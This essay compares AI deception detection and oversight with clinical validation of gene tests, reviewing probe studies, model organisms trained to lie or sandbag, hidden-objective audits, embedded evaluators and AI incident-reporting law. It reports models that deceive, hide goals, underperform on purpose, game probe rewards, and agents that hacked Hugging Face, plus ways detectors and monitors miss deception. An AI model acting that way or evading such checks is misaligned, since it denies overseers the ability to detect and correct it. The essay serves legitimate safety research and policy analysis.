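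A high AUC is a poor guide to how a probe performs at a strict cutoff. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and got an AUC of 0.979. At a cutoff that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. Longer sessions also give more chances for a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, an honest session of 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of at least one at the 2% cutoff.

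That probe read the activity of a different model from the one that deceived. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, whose weights are not public, so the researchers replayed the sessions through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that. The probe could therefore detect only what was already in the record of the session.

### No biopsy for deception

A cancer test can be checked against whether patients' cancer comes back, but confirmed cases of an AI system deceiving people on purpose are scarce, and researchers have staged most of them. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to show why staged cases may involve the wrong kind of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. People worry most about AI systems that deceive as the poker player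 does, but a model trained to give false answers may be more like the opossum, and a probe that works on one kind of deception may not work on the other.

Role-play is a problem here too, since the insider trading test casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues also gave prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked what job their author probably had. It often answered "AI safety researcher", but seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

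It is easier to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. To test detectors on such statements, Cooney and colleagues made 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known fault. One believes that the user is female. When it translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form of "pleased", but when asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The translation is fairly good evidence that this reply is a lie.

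The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the drop comes from the cutoffs, since the AUC of Apollo's probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief showed up in that reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

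Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model organism and one of their own. They used probes that read six layers instead of one and trained them on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a falsehood. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, and it always said no. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true of another, so nobody could tell which denials were lies by reading them. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, a little over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one.

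This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something about a model's beliefs that its words don't reveal. However, a much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The researchers also kept only the lies that a monitor could spot in the model's written reasoning, so the result may not hold for lies that a model never writes about.

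The probe's AUC of 0.63 was for a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. Once the conversation included an example of the model doing badly, the AUC rose to 0.93. They may well be right, but their argument shows how uncertain the ground truth is. When a gene test gives a low score to a woman whose cancer then comes back, its makers can't defend the score by disputing the relapse.

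The researchers' own model steers customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only if its instructions say the customer is a business. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms. When the instructions said the customer was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that in its free-tier role the model in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, auditors who never create the conditions for bad behaviour may miss it in the activations as well as the output.

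Probes have also had mixed results at finding sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to work out which models other researchers had trained to underperform. The probes' deception scores were clearly raised for a sandbagging model called Cedar. Another, called Oak, scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password that unlocked its full ability.

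One possible reason is that different kinds of deception share no pattern inside the network. A probe carries over to new cases only if they share an internal pattern with the old ones. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may find it each time by searching through moves, with nothing inside it that represents that kind of attack.

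### Two classifiers that always agree

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a problem that outcomes cannot solve by definition. Suppose that for every available input $x$, two classifiers give the same answer:

$C_1(x) = C_2(x)$

Suppose two models give the same answers, but only one reaches them in the way its developers intended. Outcome validation compares each model's output, $C(x)$, with the truth, so it gives both models the same result. In the eye-disease example, photographs from an unfamiliar camera revealed differences between models that had scored equally on the standard test. Marks assumes that developers have no labelled cases that would reveal such a difference.

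This could happen with AI systems that know more than people do. A classifier that reports what is true and one that reports what clever people believe would agree on every question that people can check. Developers would want the first, but they could not find out which one they had by checking its answers.

In 2024 Marks and colleagues solved a simple version of this problem. They trained a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could score perfectly by learning either the job or the gender, and it mostly learned the gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the person's job 62% of the time.

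To discover this without using the balanced set, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, known as features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each $d$ is a feature, and most of the $z$ values are zero. People guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers examined the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers and judged that 55 concerned gender, for example because they responded to female pronouns. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy at identifying jobs to 89%. Retraining the final step then raised it to 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

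That achieved something that checking outcomes could not. Someone objected that the researchers had built and labelled the features using a broad collection of text, which probably included female professors and male nurses. Marks expects the labels would have been much the same without those examples.

The harder version of the problem remains unsolved. People label a feature by looking at the texts it responds to. That is enough to see that a feature for "she" has nothing to do with a person's job, but features for "true" and "true according to clever people" would respond to the same texts. Marks expects the method to fail in that case unless researchers find better ways to work out what a feature does, perhaps from how it interacts with other features.

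### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what an audit should find. In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Those three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because the successful teams also had training data, the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped.

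*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

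The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write the openings of various texts, which the model then continued, because behaviour hidden in a model's answers as an assistant may appear in ordinary text.

Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the most thorough training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four points. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with one of these tools, which adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

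Internal access did sometimes help. One model was biased against regulation of AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI policy. Having the model continue texts worked in 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good clue that the agent couldn't interpret.

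The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow retraining may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts, so an audit that finds nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no such fault.

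### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Venet and colleagues found that random sets of genes often predicted survival, which undermined claims about what the published sets revealed. Interpretability researchers have found something similar in networks with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper describes a similar demonstration with a language model whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. A probe on the model's activations could still distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

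A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it. The activations still depend on which words went in, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" tends to go with bad reviews.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders in the same way, using trained language models and copies with random weights. An AI system described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which words would activate the feature. In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. When the researchers replaced every word with fresh random noise, the score fell almost to chance, as it should.

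But in the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score without revealing anything the network has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder with important parts fixed at or near random values still scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how well its features could be described, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in these data but recovered only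 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

The remedy is also similar to the one for gene signatures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. If that result beats all 20 of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

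A probe that does no better than this control may still be a useful alarm, just as a gene score can predict relapse without revealing what drives the cancer. But the probe's developer can't claim that it detects the model's beliefs, and a program that uses only the text might work as well. The hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues is more convincing, partly because the wording of a denial doesn't show whether it is true.

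### A lie detector or one layer of defence

The case for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive AI system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking the computation behind its words would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability is a realistic path to reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, used to agree.

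Nanda now thinks that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Current tools miss things, and nobody has a ground truth for measuring how much. A network may also contain many half-learned rules and special cases. To show that it contains no deception, researchers would have to decide how much of it they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether 90% would be enough, or 99.99%. A search for deception would be informative only if it found signs of it. A very capable system might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

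Nanda is pessimistic mainly about systems far more capable than people, and admits that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that are hard to foresee. For earlier systems, Nanda recommends interpretability as one layer among several. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and when they detect something, they can trigger a slower check that uses more.

A layer helps only to the extent that it catches cases the other layers miss. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's actions misses 20 of every 100 harmful actions, and a probe catches half of all harmful actions. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the probe catches 10 of the 20 that the monitor missed. If the probe catches only obvious cases that the monitor has already caught, it adds nothing.

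Hollinsworth and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring. In simulated sabotage by AI agents, their best probes caught more harmful steps than monitors that read the agents' actions, and used a fraction of the compute. The probes improved with more training data and generally worked better on larger models. The researchers recommend probes for any potentially risky model but warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

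Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Their models also hadn't been trained to evade the detectors. If developers used a probe's score as a reward in training, a model could learn to score well on the probe without becoming honest, as it can with any other grader.

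### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

In biology, researchers can find a pattern inside a model and then test it outside the model. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, built a model called Pleiades that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Pleiades performed well, but Prima Mente didn't know which of a huge number of possible signals it was using.

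In *Interpretability for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the model and concluded that DNA fragment lengths were important. The researchers then built a much simpler model that used only those lengths. This is a better test than asking whether the explanation sounds right, because the simple model would fail if fragment lengths carried no information about the disease.

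The classifier based on fragment lengths alone had an AUC of 0.78, and a version that added signals known from earlier research reached 0.84. Goodfire says that both generalised well to an independent group of people. But the confidence interval for fragment lengths alone runs from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.95, which suggests a test on only about two dozen people. The combined version's interval, from 0.66 to 0.97, overlaps so much with the first that we can't tell from these data whether combining the signals helped. Goodfire calls the work a pilot study, and the companies that found the signal have an interest in its success.

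A convincing test would need several hundred people, a formula fixed in advance and a laboratory with no stake in the result. It would also have to control how the samples were handled, which went wrong in the ovarian cancer blood test. When blood stands too long before processing, its white cells burst and release longer pieces of DNA. If the patients' samples had waited longer than the healthy volunteers' samples, fragment lengths would differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's. Researchers who know that the signal is fragment length can check for this, but someone with only Pleiades' output would have had little reason to look.

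## Which clinical safeguards are now applied to frontier AI?

Doctors trusted gene scores partly because researchers followed rules that made it harder to mislead themselves or others about how well the scores predicted outcomes. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general models) now follow most of these rules in some form, usually a looser one, and often do so voluntarily.

| Safeguard | Multigene test | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
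| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined intended use | One decision for a defined group of patients | None; company policies mostly list forbidden uses |
| Locked version | Formula and cutoffs stay fixed for years | Each version can stay fixed, but a successor arrives within months |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Normal in the big trials | Companies publish risk thresholds but mostly choose their own tests |
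| Validation by people who don't sell the product | Academic groups led the big trials, though makers often ran the assays | Outside evaluators work by invitation, on terms they negotiate with each developer |
| Access to raw data | Trial groups hold tumours and outcomes; makers hold some development data | Anyone can query released models; developers hold nearly everything else |
| Reporting of harm | A legal duty for FDA-regulated tests, but mostly not for laboratory-developed ones | A legal duty in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
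| Re-testing after a change | FDA review of significant changes to regulated tests | Developers usually test each release, but no US agency sets a pass mark |

### A model with no single use

Doctors can learn most of what they need to know about a gene test from one trial. But a general AI model may fix a bank's software for one customer and advise another about a divorce, and its developer can't foresee everything people will ask it to do.

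A separate trial for every use would be expensive, and some trials would give the wrong result by chance. If a developer ran 200 non-inferiority trials, each with the same 5% error rate as OPTIMA, a model just bad enough that it should fail all of them would still pass about ten. A stricter error rate would reduce these false passes but require more cases, and customers would soon find uses that no trial had covered.

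The clinical rule fits better when a company builds a narrow product on top of a general model. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the FDA can demand the same evidence for such a product as for ArteraAI Breast. This requirement doesn't protect a woman who asks an ordinary chatbot about a lump.

### Versions that change faster than trials

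TAILORx enrolled its first patients in 2006 and reported its main result in 2018, and the 21-gene formula did not change in that time. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and was reviewing Opus 5.5 by September. By the end of a five-year trial of either model, few people would still be using it.

Locking a model's weights also leaves more open to change than locking a test's formula does, because the developer can still change the controls around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on these controls as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

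One response is to assess the company instead of the model. In its pilot of February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at four developers, whether or not the developers planned to release them. This approach avoids starting again with every launch, but the findings apply only to a four-week period.

Under an FDA change control plan, a company states in advance which tests a change must pass. AI developers have no such obligation. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it may repeat red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, periodically or after changes to its systems. California requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but does not require the model to reach a particular score.

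The closest thing to an analysis plan fixed in advance is a developer's safety framework, which names the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. But how firm these thresholds are depends on how they are measured. People can dispute whether 60 is the right cutoff for Prosigna, but a score of 58 is clearly below it. It is less clear whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

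### Evaluators inside the companies

According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have used their own methods to test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research says that until recently outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before launch. It argues that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which happened much earlier in development.

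On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR employees employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. It compares the six employees to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

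Anthropic had more freedom to redact METR's largest published assessment so far, and could remove any non-public information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing.

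A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report, because the missing information could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could do harm if it sped up a race between developers. But committee members have to trust METR's judgement much as Wana trusted a score, and they have no record of past results comparable to Wana's table of what happened to earlier patients.

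OpenAI places tighter limits on its assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject and terms, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

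METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

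Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results.

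That last restriction matters more than the redactions, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. For models in internal use, the public will have to rely on a committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

Sponsors have caused similar problems in medicine, where drug companies sometimes left unfavourable trials unpublished. That is one reason a 2007 US law requires sponsors to register many trials when they begin and post the results later, so anyone can see if a trial started but its results never appeared. Apollo and Transluce provide some of the same protection by announcing what each group will study and for how long, so people will notice if either report fails to appear.

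### How independent is independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges in its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

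METR can partly answer this criticism. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. It has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for the state and can return the next year whether or not the bank liked the last report.

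The gene tests don't fully meet this standard either. Genomic Health ran the Oncotype DX assays itself, and Veracyte helped to pay for OPTIMA. The main safeguard was a division of labour. In the 2004 study of Oncotype DX, the company produced the scores while the trial group held the stored tumours and the records of who had relapsed, so neither could easily have faked a good result without the other.

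An AI developer usually runs the model and stores the transcripts, and it often writes the software that grades them. An outside group could make the evaluation partly independent by writing test questions that the developer never sees and grading the answers itself. Outsiders can do this easily with released models, and more easily than they can check gene tests. Peralice could put a new model through hundreds of runs in a couple of days, whereas a hospital that wants to check Oncotype DX has to find tumour samples and pay for each result.

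### Auditors and incident reports

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

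Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the state's law the first to do so. How useful these audits are will depend on what the auditors check. An audit that confirmed only that a company had followed its own published procedures would resemble a CLIA inspection, which does not establish whether a score predicts anything. Such an audit would still be useful, because good laboratory procedure is supposed to catch faults like MammaPrint's drift.

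Incident reporting is further along. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines are stricter than the 30 days that makers of FDA-regulated devices generally have.

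SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly than the device rules do, though. A device maker must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can be reportable without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that hacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is doubtful that a similar incident would have to be reported.

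Near misses are often the most useful thing to report, because they reveal a fault while it is still cheap to fix. Publication differs too. Anyone can read the FDA's record of the MammaPrint recall, but California keeps individual AI reports confidential and plans to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. (Medicine has its own hole here. Laboratory-developed tests mostly escape the FDA's reporting rule, though US laboratories must correct wrong results they discover and tell whoever ordered the test.)

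### Should an agency approve AI models as it approves drugs?

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed the algorithms were safe. The idea reached the US Senate in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like safety review before wide release, and Altman suggested an agency to license the most capable models. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed a fuller version in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, regulators to see the evidence directly, and industry fees to fund the oversight, as drug company fees fund much of the FDA's drug review.

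The best argument for this is about incentives. US drug makers began routinely running rigorous trials after a 1962 law required them to prove that their drugs worked. The developer of Oncotype DX gathered its evidence without FDA approval, but insurers and guideline panels wanted proof before they would pay for the test or recommend it. AI customers also want proof that a model is useful, but they have less reason to demand proof that it won't harm somebody else. For example, the agents in one evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which was not a party to that evaluation.

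In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would not suit AI well. It is hard to say what the product is when other companies modify a model and build on it. Regulators also know far less about a model's possible harms than about a drug's, and those harms may spread beyond its users. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and they think better tests and experience with lighter rules could overcome some of the difficulties.

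Staged trials are the part of the drug system that transfers most easily to AI. Drug companies start with a few dozen volunteers and move on to thousands only if the early results are acceptable. An AI developer could do this much faster. If a model will eventually handle 100 million requests a day, giving it 1% of them for three days would test it on three million requests. If none fails, that is about enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million. The limits on what a clean record can prove would still apply.

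But unlike a drug, which has no effect until someone takes it, an AI model can do damage before it is released. Approval only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face. The first stage would have to begin inside the company, before staff gave a new model access to the company's own systems, and regulators would need to be present or rely on evaluators who were there.

Another objection is that slow approval deprives people of whatever good the model would have done, much as Alex John London complains about rejecting accurate but unexplained predictors. Licensing may also protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. But approval need not wait for perfect evidence, and the FDA cleared MammaPrint long before the MINDACT trial reported its results.

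It is less clear how an agency would recall a model. Agendia could send its representatives to doctors with corrected results, and a drug company can remove its drug from pharmacies. But once a developer has published a model's weights, people anywhere can keep copies despite a recall. An American agency would also have no direct power over a model that a foreign company trained and ran abroad. For now the US government has only the accord, which the White House was considering turning into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
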